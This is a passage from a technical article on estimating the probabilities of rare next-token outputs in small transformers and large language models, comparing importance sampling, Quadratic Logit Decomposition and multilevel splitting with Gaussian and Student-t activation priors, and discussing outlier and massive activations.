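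One baseline estimates the mean and variance of each threshold input by sampling and then assumes a Gaussian, much like Wu and Hilton's simplest baseline. Computing the mean and variance by cumulant propagation instead gives similar accuracy, so most of the error comes from the Gaussian assumption. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples improves the result, and computing that cumulant by propagation improves it further. The tails over inputs in these networks therefore need a correction to the Gaussian, but are close enough to Gaussian for a correction to work.

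The method relies on this closeness. A neuron's input is a sum of many terms with unstructured random weights, so the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian, and the higher cumulants become small as the width grows. A small skewness can still matter in the far tail. Consider a gamma variable with skewness 0.1, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1:

| Threshold | Gaussian | With third-cumulant correction | True probability |
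|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.94 × 10⁻³ | 2.00 × 10⁻³ |
| 5.61 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The correction recovers nearly all of the difference at 10⁻³ but leaves the estimate almost three times too low at 10⁻⁷. It does not change the estimate for the sum of 512 Student-t variables, because the third cumulant of any symmetric distribution is zero. At 6.2 standard deviations (the threshold s = 8 in the earlier table), the true probability is 4.2 × 10⁻⁸, but a third-order expansion gives the Gaussian value of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 150 times too small.

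Training removes the main reason to expect small cumulants, because trained weights are no longer independent random numbers. Wu and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for trained networks, and suggest that an extension might have to separate the structure learned in training from the remaining randomness. Normalisation still applies after training, so the logits of a trained language model remain bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the limit. At tail probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, a Gaussian, an exponential or a power law may fit them best, depending on the weights and the input distribution, so the shape of the tail there has to be measured on trained models.

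## Rare next tokens in small transformers: what each estimator assumes about tails

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark from small transformers that is the closest thing to a set of known answers for trained language models. They used it to compare four estimators. Each estimator performs well only if rare outputs arise in a particular way, so the estimators' errors give some information about the tails.

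### The benchmark

The three models have one, two and four layers, and each has a final activation with 512 coordinates and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton feed them random inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn from eight distributions. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another Python tokens ending in a colon, and another Spanish words. The inputs have realistic word frequencies, but they are not real text because the tokens within each distribution are independent. Independence also makes it possible to compute the exact probability of every input, which importance sampling requires.

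For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs and counted how often each token had the largest logit. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 eligible tokens in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model, so there were 5,926 targets in total.

The relative error of a reference value is 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu calculate that it falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷. Every target has at least five hits, because four hits correspond to a probability just below 10⁻⁹. In the one-layer model, 480 of the 2,048 targets have fewer than 20 hits.

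The cutoff also makes the rarest reference values somewhat too high on average. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ collects five or more hits about 7% of the time, and its reference value is then more than twice the true probability. An accurate estimator will therefore seem to underestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

Each estimator may run the model roughly 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times per target. With this budget, plain sampling would produce even a target of probability 10⁻⁵ only 0.66 times on average, so it would return zero for most targets.

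Wu and Hilton score an estimate by its Itakura–Saito loss, r − log r − 1, where r is the reference value divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they replace every estimate x by ax^c + b before scoring it. They choose a, b and c separately for each method, model and distribution to minimise the loss against the reference values of the other targets. As Parulekar and Liu object, nobody could do this in practice, because the reference values are what the methods are supposed to estimate.

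The fit also makes the scores harder to interpret. If a method overestimates every probability by a factor of 500, setting a = 1/500 removes the error. If a method returns zero for half the targets, b replaces those zeros with a sensible constant. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a method distinguishes rarer targets from less rare ones.

### A Gaussian fitted to the margin

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents Gaussian Logit Difference as a simple baseline. The method computes the margin on 65,536 random inputs, takes its mean m and standard deviation s, and returns P(G > −m/s), the probability that a Gaussian margin would be positive.

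It barely beat a constant. In the one-layer model, its average loss over six of the distributions is 2.33, compared with 2.46 for giving every target the same probability. (For targets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its loss is 2.4, so the second figure is about what one would expect.)

The margins are probably not Gaussian, but a poor score after fitting the power c is not a clean test of their tail. If the true tail were heavier than Gaussian by a similar amount for every target, the fitted c could correct much of the error, so a poor score suggests that the error varies a lot from target to target. A non-Gaussian margin also wouldn't show that the activations are non-Gaussian, because the margin subtracts the largest of 48,261 other logits, and a maximum of Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian.

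### Tilting the inputs

Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling that use exponential tilting. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) multiplies the probability of each input by an exponential of the target's logit, and samples from the resulting distribution with a random walk that changes one token at a time. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) replaces the logit with a linear approximation, which is a sum with one term per position. Since the positions are independent, tilting by this sum tilts each token separately, as in the Gaussian sums at the start.

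These tilts always exist, because the normalising constant is finite when there are finitely many inputs, but the sampler may still miss the event. Parulekar and Liu report that both methods often return zero for the rarest targets because none of the sampled inputs produces the token. We can infer little about the shape of the tail from such a zero, since the inputs that do produce it may be hard to reach by following the gradient of the target's logit.

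### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works on activations instead of inputs. It uses the final activation v after normalisation. With n = 65,536 random inputs, it proceeds as follows:

1. Record the n activations and compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Choose a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and replace each v by u = A⁻¹(v − μ). This step, known as whitening, gives every coordinate of u mean 0 and variance 1, and makes all pairs of coordinates uncorrelated.
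3. Find the shortest vector u for which the target has the largest logit, and let d be the unit vector in its direction.
4. Split each activation into u = ad + b, where the number a = d·u is the part along d and the vector b is everything perpendicular to it.
5. Combine the a of every sample with the b of every sample, and return the fraction of these n² artificial activations for which the target wins.

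This gives 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, and the smallest possible estimate above zero is 1/n² = 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The program does not need to list all the pairs. For a fixed b, each logit is a linear function of a, so the target beats a particular rival when a satisfies a linear inequality. Together, the 48,261 inequalities restrict a to a single interval in which the target wins. Once the program has sorted the observed values of a, it can quickly find how many fall in that interval. QLD uses the same activations for all 256 targets, so it needs much less compute than the two importance samplers.

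If a and b are independent, combining a from one sample with b from another gives the same distribution as a real activation. Each such pair then produces the target token with probability exactly p, and the estimate is practically unbiased whatever the tails of a and b. Whitening guarantees only that a and b are uncorrelated. This implies independence if the activations are jointly Gaussian, but in general it is a much weaker condition.

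QLD is close to conditional Monte Carlo. For each sampled b, conditional Monte Carlo would hold back a and compute the exact probability, given b, that a falls in the winning interval. QLD instead uses the distribution of a over all inputs, which causes bias if a and b are dependent. It estimates that distribution by counting observed values, so it assigns no probability to values of a outside the observed range. QLD also does not require the held-back term to be the largest, as Asmussen–Kroese does.

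### An equal split needs light tails

According to Wu and Hilton, QLD has an advantage over plain sampling only if a and b contribute about equally to the rare output. They illustrate this with two independent standard Gaussian parts:

- If the target wins when a + b exceeds a threshold, about p^(−1/2) samples suffice to get a positive estimate reliably.
- If it wins when a + 2b exceeds a threshold, about p^(−5/9) samples are needed.
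- If it wins when a alone exceeds a threshold, QLD needs about 1/p samples, like plain sampling.

These exponents come from comparing the largest values in a sample with the threshold. The largest of n Gaussian draws is about √(2 log n). Recombination can pair the largest a with the largest b, so it reaches any threshold up to their weighted sum. Ignoring constants, 65,536 samples reach probabilities down to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the first case, 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the third.

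For p = 10⁻⁸ and an equal split, the most likely way to cross the threshold is for both parts to be about 3.97. Each part exceeds that value with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly √p on a logarithmic scale. A run of 65,536 samples contains two or three such values of a and as many of b, but almost never both in the same activation. The estimate is still rough, with a relative error of about 165% by numerical integration, compared with 3,900% for plain sampling with the same number of samples.

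With heavy tails the advantage disappears. Suppose a and b are independent Pareto variables with tail (1 + x)^(−3), and the target wins when a + b > 584, which has probability p of about 10⁻⁸. By the single big jump principle, either a or b must supply nearly the whole total, and each does so with probability about p/2. The largest of 65,536 draws is typically about 45, so even the largest a and the largest b together fall far short of 584. More than 99.9% of runs return zero. In most of the others, one draw exceeds 584 on its own, so every pair that includes it counts as a win, and the estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1,500 times too high.

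The two-term Weibull sums from earlier, with tail exp(−x^β) and probabilities between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁸, show where recombination stops working.

| β | Threshold | Typical largest of 65,536 draws | Largest a plus largest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 115,000 | 15,100 | 30,300 |
| 0.5 | 339 | 123 | 246 |
| 0.75 | 48.6 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 3.33 | 6.66 |

For β = 0.25 and 0.5, the two largest values sum to less than the threshold, so QLD usually returns zero. From β = 0.75 upwards, their sum just reaches it. The need for an equal split is therefore in effect a light-tail condition, although QLD never fits a tail. A slightly heavy tail can still meet this condition at these probabilities.

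The justification for the choice of d also assumes that u is Gaussian. The shortest winning vector is the most probable winning activation if u is standard Gaussian, but if the coordinates are independent and heavy-tailed, the most probable one may have a single very large coordinate. As long as the two parts are independent, a poor choice of d only reduces efficiency. Even a perfect choice does not ensure an equal split between the parts. If the target had a single rival, the shortest winning vector would point straight at the boundary between them, a alone would determine the outcome, and QLD would be no better than plain sampling. The method needs many rivals, so that b must also be favourable for the target to win.

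### The original scores and the corrections

The table gives the losses Wu and Hilton report for the one-layer model on six of the distributions, after the fit to the reference values.

| Inputs | Constant | Gaussian Logit Difference | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal strings | 2.59 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| Capitalised tokens from code | 2.59 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 1.20 | 2.02 |
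| Code ending in a colon | 2.78 | 2.71 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| Code starting with "if" | 2.24 | 2.19 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| Text in capitals | 2.66 | 2.61 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 2.40 |
| English words | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
| Average | 2.46 | 2.33 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

The best average score, 1.42, is no better than that of a method that overestimates every probability tenfold. Wu and Hilton concluded that importance sampling outperforms methods that extrapolate from activations, and Hilton still ranked it ahead of QLD in his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*.

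Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public QLD code. The routine that finds the shortest winning vector starts at the origin and repeatedly moves the vector to satisfy an inequality it violates. The code was supposed to tolerate tiny violations, but a sign error made it treat some satisfied inequalities as violated. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in this tolerance and expected them not to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu report that their fix improves QLD.

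They also score the methods differently. They drop the fit and use a loss of their own, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which remains finite when an estimate is zero. In its nearly symmetric version, an error by a factor m in either direction costs about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), or 3.0 for a factor of ten. The average losses over all eight distributions are:

| Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | Corrected QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
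| 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 |
| 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 |
| 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 |

QLD now does much better than both importance samplers. We cannot attribute the reversal to the bug fix alone, because the fit and the loss also changed. The new loss penalizes estimates of zero more heavily for less rare targets. With the shift used here, the loss for a zero is about 33 at the rarest reference value and about 3,400 at 10⁻⁵. The importance samplers' average losses therefore depend heavily on how often they return zero, or nearly zero, for targets near the upper end of the probability range.

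### Where the overestimation comes from

The unfitted estimates revealed something that the original scores had hidden. Parulekar and Liu find that QLD systematically overestimates, and most severely for the rarest tokens. Its loss by number of reference hits shows the pattern:

| Hits in 2³² samples | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 | 139 | 108 | 95 |
| 20–49 | 96 | 76 | 72 |
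| 50–199 | 73 | 51 | 45 |
| 200–1,999 | 34 | 36 | 33 |
| 2,000 or more | 14 | 15 | 10 |

The losses in the first row can only come from overestimates. For a target with fewer than 20 hits, even an estimate of zero gives a loss of at most 69, which is less than the average in all three models. A loss of 139 corresponds to an estimate about 5,000 times too high, and a loss of 14 to one about 80 times too high. Large errors dominate these averages, so the typical factor is smaller. Noise in the reference values cannot explain the overestimates, because it is far too small and the cutoff at 10⁻⁹ biases the comparison in the other direction.

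A missed single jump would instead make QLD's estimate too low, and usually zero, because none of the 65,536 samples would contain the value of a or b that the rare output requires. A run that happens to contain the jump gives an overestimate, but that cannot happen for most targets at once. Independent parts would give an unbiased estimate whatever their tails, so systematic overestimation means that the parts are dependent. Values of a and b that each favour the target must occur together less often in real activations than in recombined ones.

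An invented example shows how whitening can leave such a dependence in place. Suppose one token in the last position adds 10 to a, another adds 10 to b, and each appears in one input out of 1,000. The rest of a and b is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.9, so each part has a variance of about 1. The two tokens cannot both occupy the last position, so the correlation between a and b is slightly negative, but at −0.0001 it is too small for whitening to make a difference. If the target wins when a + b exceeds 16.6, its true probability is about 10⁻⁹. Among 65,536 samples, about 66 have the large a and about 66 the large b, and recombination pairs them with each other some 4,300 times. These pairs correspond to no possible input, but they make up most of the artificial activations that produce the target, so QLD returns 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the true probability.

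The two parts, a and b, are certainly dependent, because normalisation places the activations almost exactly on an ellipsoid, as described earlier. For a given b, at most two values of a put the activation on that surface, so recombined activations generally lie off it. This effect alone is probably small. For activations spread uniformly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, with an equal split and p = 10⁻⁸, recombination overestimates by about a quarter. Other kinds of dependence lower the estimate. If both parts share one heavy-tailed random length, as in a multivariate Student-t distribution, large values of a tend to coincide with large values of b, and recombination breaks up these pairs.

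Wu and Hilton noted that QLD stops improving as the number of samples grows, and attributed this to the independence assumption. A larger sample would eventually include a missed jump, but it would not remove the bias from dependence. Parulekar and Liu also ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and the typical spread between runs was at most about 10%. Their code reuses stored activations, which weakens this evidence. If all five runs used the same ones, they would agree even if those activations missed an important part of the tail.

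QLD also appears to severely underestimate some probabilities in their results. They report a second version of their loss, which is essentially the Itakura–Saito loss without the fit. In this version, the loss for an overestimate is never above 20, because no estimate exceeds 1. Yet QLD's average loss is above 20 in seven of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, and it reaches 14,600 for hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model. In each of these seven, the estimate for at least one target must therefore be far too low. For text in capitals in the two-layer model, a single estimate about 10,000 times too low would be enough to produce the average of 42. Such errors could come from missed jumps or from a dependence that makes large values of a and b coincide.

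The overestimation therefore doesn't settle whether the tails are light or heavy. Large jumps in one part can cause it if they are common enough to appear in the sample, as in the example with the two tokens. Missed jumps could also affect many more targets without being noticed, if the bias from dependence outweighs their effect. Examining the activations behind the reference hits could distinguish these cases. An output of probability 10⁻⁸ occurs about 43 times in 2³² samples, and the activations from those samples would show whether a and b were both moderately large or one of them was far outside the range that QLD samples.

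## Gaussian against Student-t activation models in the same transformers

We cannot tell from the errors of Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) whether the tails are light or heavy. Parulekar and Liu also developed an estimator that assumes a particular tail. It draws activations from an activation prior, a fitted probability distribution used in place of the true one. They tried Gaussian and Student-t priors on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, so we can compare each prior's estimates with the reference probabilities.

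### Raising the threshold in stages

The method is Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. For thresholds L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0 on the margin s,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Twenty factors of 0.4, for example, multiply to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor. GA-AMLS works as follows:

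1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, record each final activation a before layer normalisation, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Whiten the activations as in QLD, setting u = A⁻¹(a − μ) with AAᵀ = Σ.
3. As the prior for u, take a product of 512 independent Student-t distributions with five degrees of freedom.
4. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activations. Compute the margin of each by turning u back into a and applying the model's normalisation and output matrix.
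5. Set the next threshold at the 60th percentile of the margins, or at 0 if that is lower. Record the share of activations that reach it, discard the others, and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
6. Move each activation 900 times by a small random step with a drift towards more probable values. Reject every move that takes the margin below the current threshold, and accept or reject the others by a rule that keeps the population distributed according to the prior above that threshold.
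7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the threshold reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

If step 6 produced independent draws at every stage, the estimate of the target's probability under the prior would be nearly unbiased, with a relative error of about 12% for 20 stages. The real activations affect μ, Σ and the first factor but little else, so an error in the prior's tail passes directly into the estimate.

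The drift follows the gradient of the prior's log density, so the program never has to differentiate the model. Without the drift, the median tuning loss was 2.10 times as high, even with twice as many moves. The method still takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD.

### Results with the default prior

On the nearly symmetric loss, Parulekar and Liu report a clear advantage over QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models but a near tie in the two-layer model. The hexadecimal inputs account for much of the difference between models, so the table also gives averages without them.

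| Layers | QLD, all inputs | GA-AMLS, all inputs | QLD, without hexadecimal | GA-AMLS, without hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 47.2 | 12.4 |

A loss of 17 corresponds to an error by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 corresponds to a factor of about 1,300. GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. The four exceptions are the hexadecimal strings and the English words in both the two-layer and four-layer models.

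GA-AMLS has its largest advantage on the rarest targets. On those with fewer than 20 reference hits, its average loss is about 18 in every model, compared with 95 to 139 for QLD. Always returning zero would give a loss of at least 33 per target, so avoiding overestimates doesn't fully explain GA-AMLS's low loss. On targets with at least 2,000 hits, however, its loss is 89 in the two-layer model and 31 in the four-layer model, compared with 15 and 10 for QLD. Across all targets with at least 20 hits, QLD has the lower average loss in the two-layer model, 38 against 45 for GA-AMLS.

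Some of the remaining errors are severe underestimates. The average loss for hexadecimal inputs in the two-layer model is 152,000 on the version that penalises underestimates heavily. The loss for an overestimate can hardly exceed 20 on this version. QLD does better than GA-AMLS on it in all three models because QLD's errors are mostly overestimates.

### Changing the tail of the prior

Parulekar and Liu chose the prior by testing configurations on 100 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, high enough for plain sampling to provide reference values. Configurations with a Gaussian prior had a median tuning loss 5.12 times that of the matching configurations with a Student-t prior.

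They then varied the degrees of freedom in a test aimed at hard cases, using 12 targets from each of three input distributions in the two-layer model, with one run per target. They counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On the hexadecimal inputs, this happened for 0, 1 and 6 of the 12 targets with 3, 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, and for 11 with the Gaussian, which corresponds to infinitely many. On the English words and the code ending in a colon, the choice of prior made little difference.

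Twelve targets are enough to distinguish 11 failures from one, but too few to distinguish one failure from none. With one failure in 12, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.2% to 38%. The count also leaves out overestimates, so a prior that made every output far too likely would get a perfect score. The result for three degrees of freedom therefore doesn't show that three fits better than five, which Parulekar and Liu describe as a tuned compromise.

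The last experiment kept five degrees of freedom but replaced the 512 independent coordinates with a multivariate Student-t distribution, whose coordinates share one random scale factor. Failures on the hexadecimal inputs fell from one to zero, and the other two input distributions had none under either prior. Parulekar and Liu take this as a sign that the independence of the coordinates is a limitation, but the evidence is weak because the whole difference comes from one run on one target.

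Poor sampling could also produce low estimates. If the 900 moves in step 6 left the copies too close to where they started, the population might never reach some of the activations that produce the target. Parulekar and Liu checked this in three ways:

- The program accepted close to 57% of the proposed moves, its target rate, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates.
- The margin of a moving activation forgot its earlier values within roughly 9 to 13 moves in the runs they display.
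- In five runs on each of 264 targets, the typical spread between runs was at most about 26%, while the errors for different targets typically varied by factors from 5 to more than 1,000.

These checks make an obvious sampling failure unlikely. The first is the weakest, because the program adjusts its step size to reach that acceptance rate. The second tracks only the margin. Suppose a target can win through a large value in either of two coordinates. If sampling starts from an activation with a large first coordinate, the margin may change quickly without the sampler ever switching to the second coordinate, because the values in between are less probable. The repeated runs would probably reveal this problem if they settled on different coordinates, but not if they all missed the same one.

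If the sampler works, the 11 failures show that a Gaussian is the wrong model of the activations for these targets. The Gaussian prior has the same mean and covariance as the recorded activations, but it makes most of these outputs at least 1,000 times too rare. Parulekar and Liu draw the stronger conclusion that heavy tails in the prior are essential for reaching the rare outputs.

### The spread changes along with the tail

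The scale of the prior is a problem for that conclusion. The published algorithm gives each Student-t distribution scale 1, and Parulekar and Liu describe no rescaling when they change the degrees of freedom, ν. A Student-t variable with scale 1 has variance ν/(ν − 2), so unless their code corrects for this, lowering ν widens the whole distribution as well as making its tail heavier.

The default prior is too wide even for ordinary activations. After whitening, the recorded activations have an average squared length of 512, but the average under the default prior is 853.

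As a simple example, suppose the margin is a linear function of u, and the target wins when a weighted sum of the coordinates, with squared weights adding up to 1, exceeds 6.0. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 gives this event a probability of 10⁻⁹. The table shows how this probability changes if we keep the prior Gaussian and adjust only its variance to match each Student-t setting.

| Degrees of freedom in the experiment | Variance per coordinate | Gaussian probability with that variance | Failures on hexadecimal inputs |
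|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 of 12 |
| 5 | 5/3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 of 12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 11 of 12 |

Raising the variance to 5/3 multiplies the probability by about 1,700 without any heavy tail. The effect is stronger for an estimate that is too low. If the Gaussian prior gave an estimate of 10⁻¹² for a target whose true probability is 10⁻⁹, that would count as a failure. With a variance of 5/3, the estimate would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 25 times too high but would not count as a failure.

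The tuning result has the same problem. At a Gaussian probability of 10⁻⁴, in the middle of the tuning range, the larger variance alone raises the estimate about twentyfold.

The experiment lacks a Gaussian control with variance 5/3, which would match the variance of the Student-t prior. If that Gaussian also failed on only about one target in 12, the heavy tail would be unnecessary. Rescaling the Student-t prior to variance 1 would test whether the heavy tail helps without the extra variance. Variance does not confound the comparison between independent coordinates and a shared length, provided both priors use scale 1, because their variances are then equal.

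### One coordinate or many

How much the tail adds beyond the variance depends on which combination of coordinates has to become large. If the event depends on a single coordinate, the full Student-t tail applies. If it depends equally on all 512, the prior for their combination is the Student-t sum described earlier, which is approximately Gaussian down to a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The next table gives the probability of exceeding 6.0 in each case.

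| Prior for each coordinate | One coordinate | 512 coordinates, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Gaussian, variance 5/3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Student-t, rescaled to variance 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Student-t, scale 1 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With equal weights, the default prior raises the probability from 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of that increase comes from the variance. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution of the same variance raises the probability by less than 40%. With a single coordinate, the tail matters much more than the variance. The multivariate Student-t prior gives a probability of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ in every direction, which is 400 times what the default prior gives with equal weights.

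Whether a direction lies along one coordinate or is spread over hundreds can also depend on the choice of A, which is arbitrary because rotating the whitened coordinates gives another matrix that satisfies AAᵀ = Σ. Rotation does not affect a Gaussian prior or a multivariate Student-t prior, but it changes a product of Student-t distributions, so the same target can get a different probability under that prior.

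The recorded activations contain 33.6 million coordinate values, which could show directly whether the individual coordinates have heavy tails. About 9,600 of these values would exceed 6 if every coordinate had a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and variance 1, but probably none would if every coordinate were Gaussian.

Parulekar and Liu plot only the variance of each coordinate before and after whitening. Before whitening, a few coordinates have far larger variances than the others, but a Gaussian can have any set of variances, and whitening removes the differences. They acknowledge that the plot does not establish a Student-t fit.

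Even clear departures from a Gaussian would not have to come from a heavy tail. Suppose that, as in the two-token example for QLD, a token in one input out of 1,000 adds 10 to a coordinate that is otherwise Gaussian noise. The coordinate exceeds 8 about once in 1,000 inputs, whereas a Gaussian with the same variance exceeds 8 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The tail is still light, because the jump can never be larger than 10. A Student-t prior would come closer than the Gaussian here because it makes large values more common, but it has the wrong shape.

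### What layer normalisation changes

The linear example probably overstates the effect of variance, because these models apply layer normalisation before computing the logits. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which discards the activation's length. If μ were zero, widening the prior would therefore not change which logit is largest.

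The extra variance therefore has an effect only through μ, by making the random part of the activation larger relative to the fixed part. A wider prior helps much as in the linear example if a target is rare because the average activation lies far outside the region where the target wins, but it hardly helps if the target is rare because that region is narrow and μ is small. Normalisation is less of a problem for the heavy-tail explanation, since a single very large coordinate changes the activation's direction.

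If the linear example applied to the other two input distributions and the default estimates were about right, switching to the Gaussian prior would have produced failures for every target rarer than about 4 × 10⁻⁶. But the failure rate hardly changed, so for these inputs either normalisation removed much of the effect or the default estimates were too high. For the hexadecimal inputs, where the prior did matter, the experiment cannot separate the effect of variance from that of the tail.

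### Activations that no input produces

Parulekar and Liu name mismatch between the prior and the true activations as a main limitation of their method. One form of mismatch would remain even if every coordinate had the right tail, because the sampler moves through a continuous space and may reach activations that no finite sequence of tokens can produce. Fitting the mean and covariance to real activations keeps the samples in roughly the right region but does not rule out such activations. QLD has the same problem when it recombines parts of different activations.

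Such activations can make an estimate too high, which could hide a tail that is too light. A Gaussian prior might assign too little probability to the real activations that produce a target, yet the estimate could come close to the reference value because it also includes activations that no input can produce. Confirming the prior would therefore require both an accurate estimate and inputs whose activations resemble the sampled ones. Parulekar and Liu recommend combining their estimates with checks on actual inputs.

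All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu have not tested whether a Student-t prior on whitened coordinates would still be adequate for modern models, which are much larger.

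## Large language models: outlier activations and extreme-value forecasts

Rare outputs depend on how activations vary from one input to the next. Some activations in large language models are thousands of times larger than their neighbours, but the largest ones vary little relative to their size, so their size alone is not strong evidence of heavy tails. Forecasts of rare behaviour are less direct evidence about activations, but they concern variation over inputs.

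### Outlier features

Interest in these large values came from quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A common 8-bit scheme scales a block of numbers so that the largest magnitude becomes 127, then rounds each number to an integer. If one number is 20 times larger in magnitude than the rest, the others are rounded to about 13 of the 255 available levels.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) showed that this scheme breaks down as models grow. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the scheme raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.45 to 19.08. They traced the problem to a few coordinates, called outlier features, whose magnitude reaches 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the positions in a text. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers appeared in every layer and at 75% of positions. Each sequence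 contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

A value that occurs at 75% of positions is not a rare event, even if it is an outlier among the coordinates. The difference appears in the kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance. If 6 of 4,096 coordinates equal 20 and the others are standard Gaussian, the kurtosis over the coordinates is about 94, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But if one of those six equals 20 at 75% of positions and is standard Gaussian elsewhere, its kurtosis over positions is only about 2.4.

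### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme phenomenon. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model, the largest activation was 2,622, while the median magnitude was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest was 7,100 and the median 0.3. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the LLaMA2-7B example are massive activations. They lie in two fixed coordinates and occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Neither coordinate is among the outlier features that Sun and colleagues found in the same model using Dettmers and colleagues' definition.

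They also measured how much the largest activations vary over 100 text sequences:

| Model | Activation | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Largest | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | 5.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Second largest | −1,507.0 | 83.0 | 5.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Largest | −1,277.5 | 14.6 | 1.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Second largest | −787.8 | 8.0 | 1.0% |

Replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their means left the perplexity on one test set unchanged at 5.47, while setting them to zero made it infinite. "Massive Activations in Large Language Models" concludes that these activations act as constants that the model needs but that carry almost no information about the input.

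These constants do not support the Student-t prior that Parulekar and Liu fitted to small transformers, because whitening removes the mean. If we standardise the largest LLaMA2-7B activation by itself, its usual value of 2,557 becomes 0 and a value of 2,800 becomes 1.7.

However, the measurements don't show that the remaining variation is light-tailed. A hundred sequences are too few to measure events with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and average perplexity would hardly change if a massive activation mattered for only one input in a million.

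Measuring the tail over inputs requires fixing the layer, coordinate and position, because pooling positions can make the tail look heavy when it isn't. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations occur only at the first token. If such a coordinate has values of ordinary size at the other 4,095 positions, its kurtosis over all positions is around 4,000, even though the value at each position may be nearly the same for every input.

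Some massive activations depend on the input. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at words such as "and" and "of", so changing the word at a given position can turn an ordinary value into an enormous one. Such jumps can be rare and large without producing a power-law tail, as in the earlier example where one token adds a fixed amount to a coordinate. Sun and colleagues also found that massive activations shrink in the last few layers, which limits their direct effect on the logits.

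### What produces them

Newer models also have massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma-3 exceeded about 65,500, the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can hold, and became infinite. The cause was an interaction between successive normalisation steps, one of which produced excessively large values. Normalisation bounds an activation, but the learned gain applied afterwards can make the bound very high.

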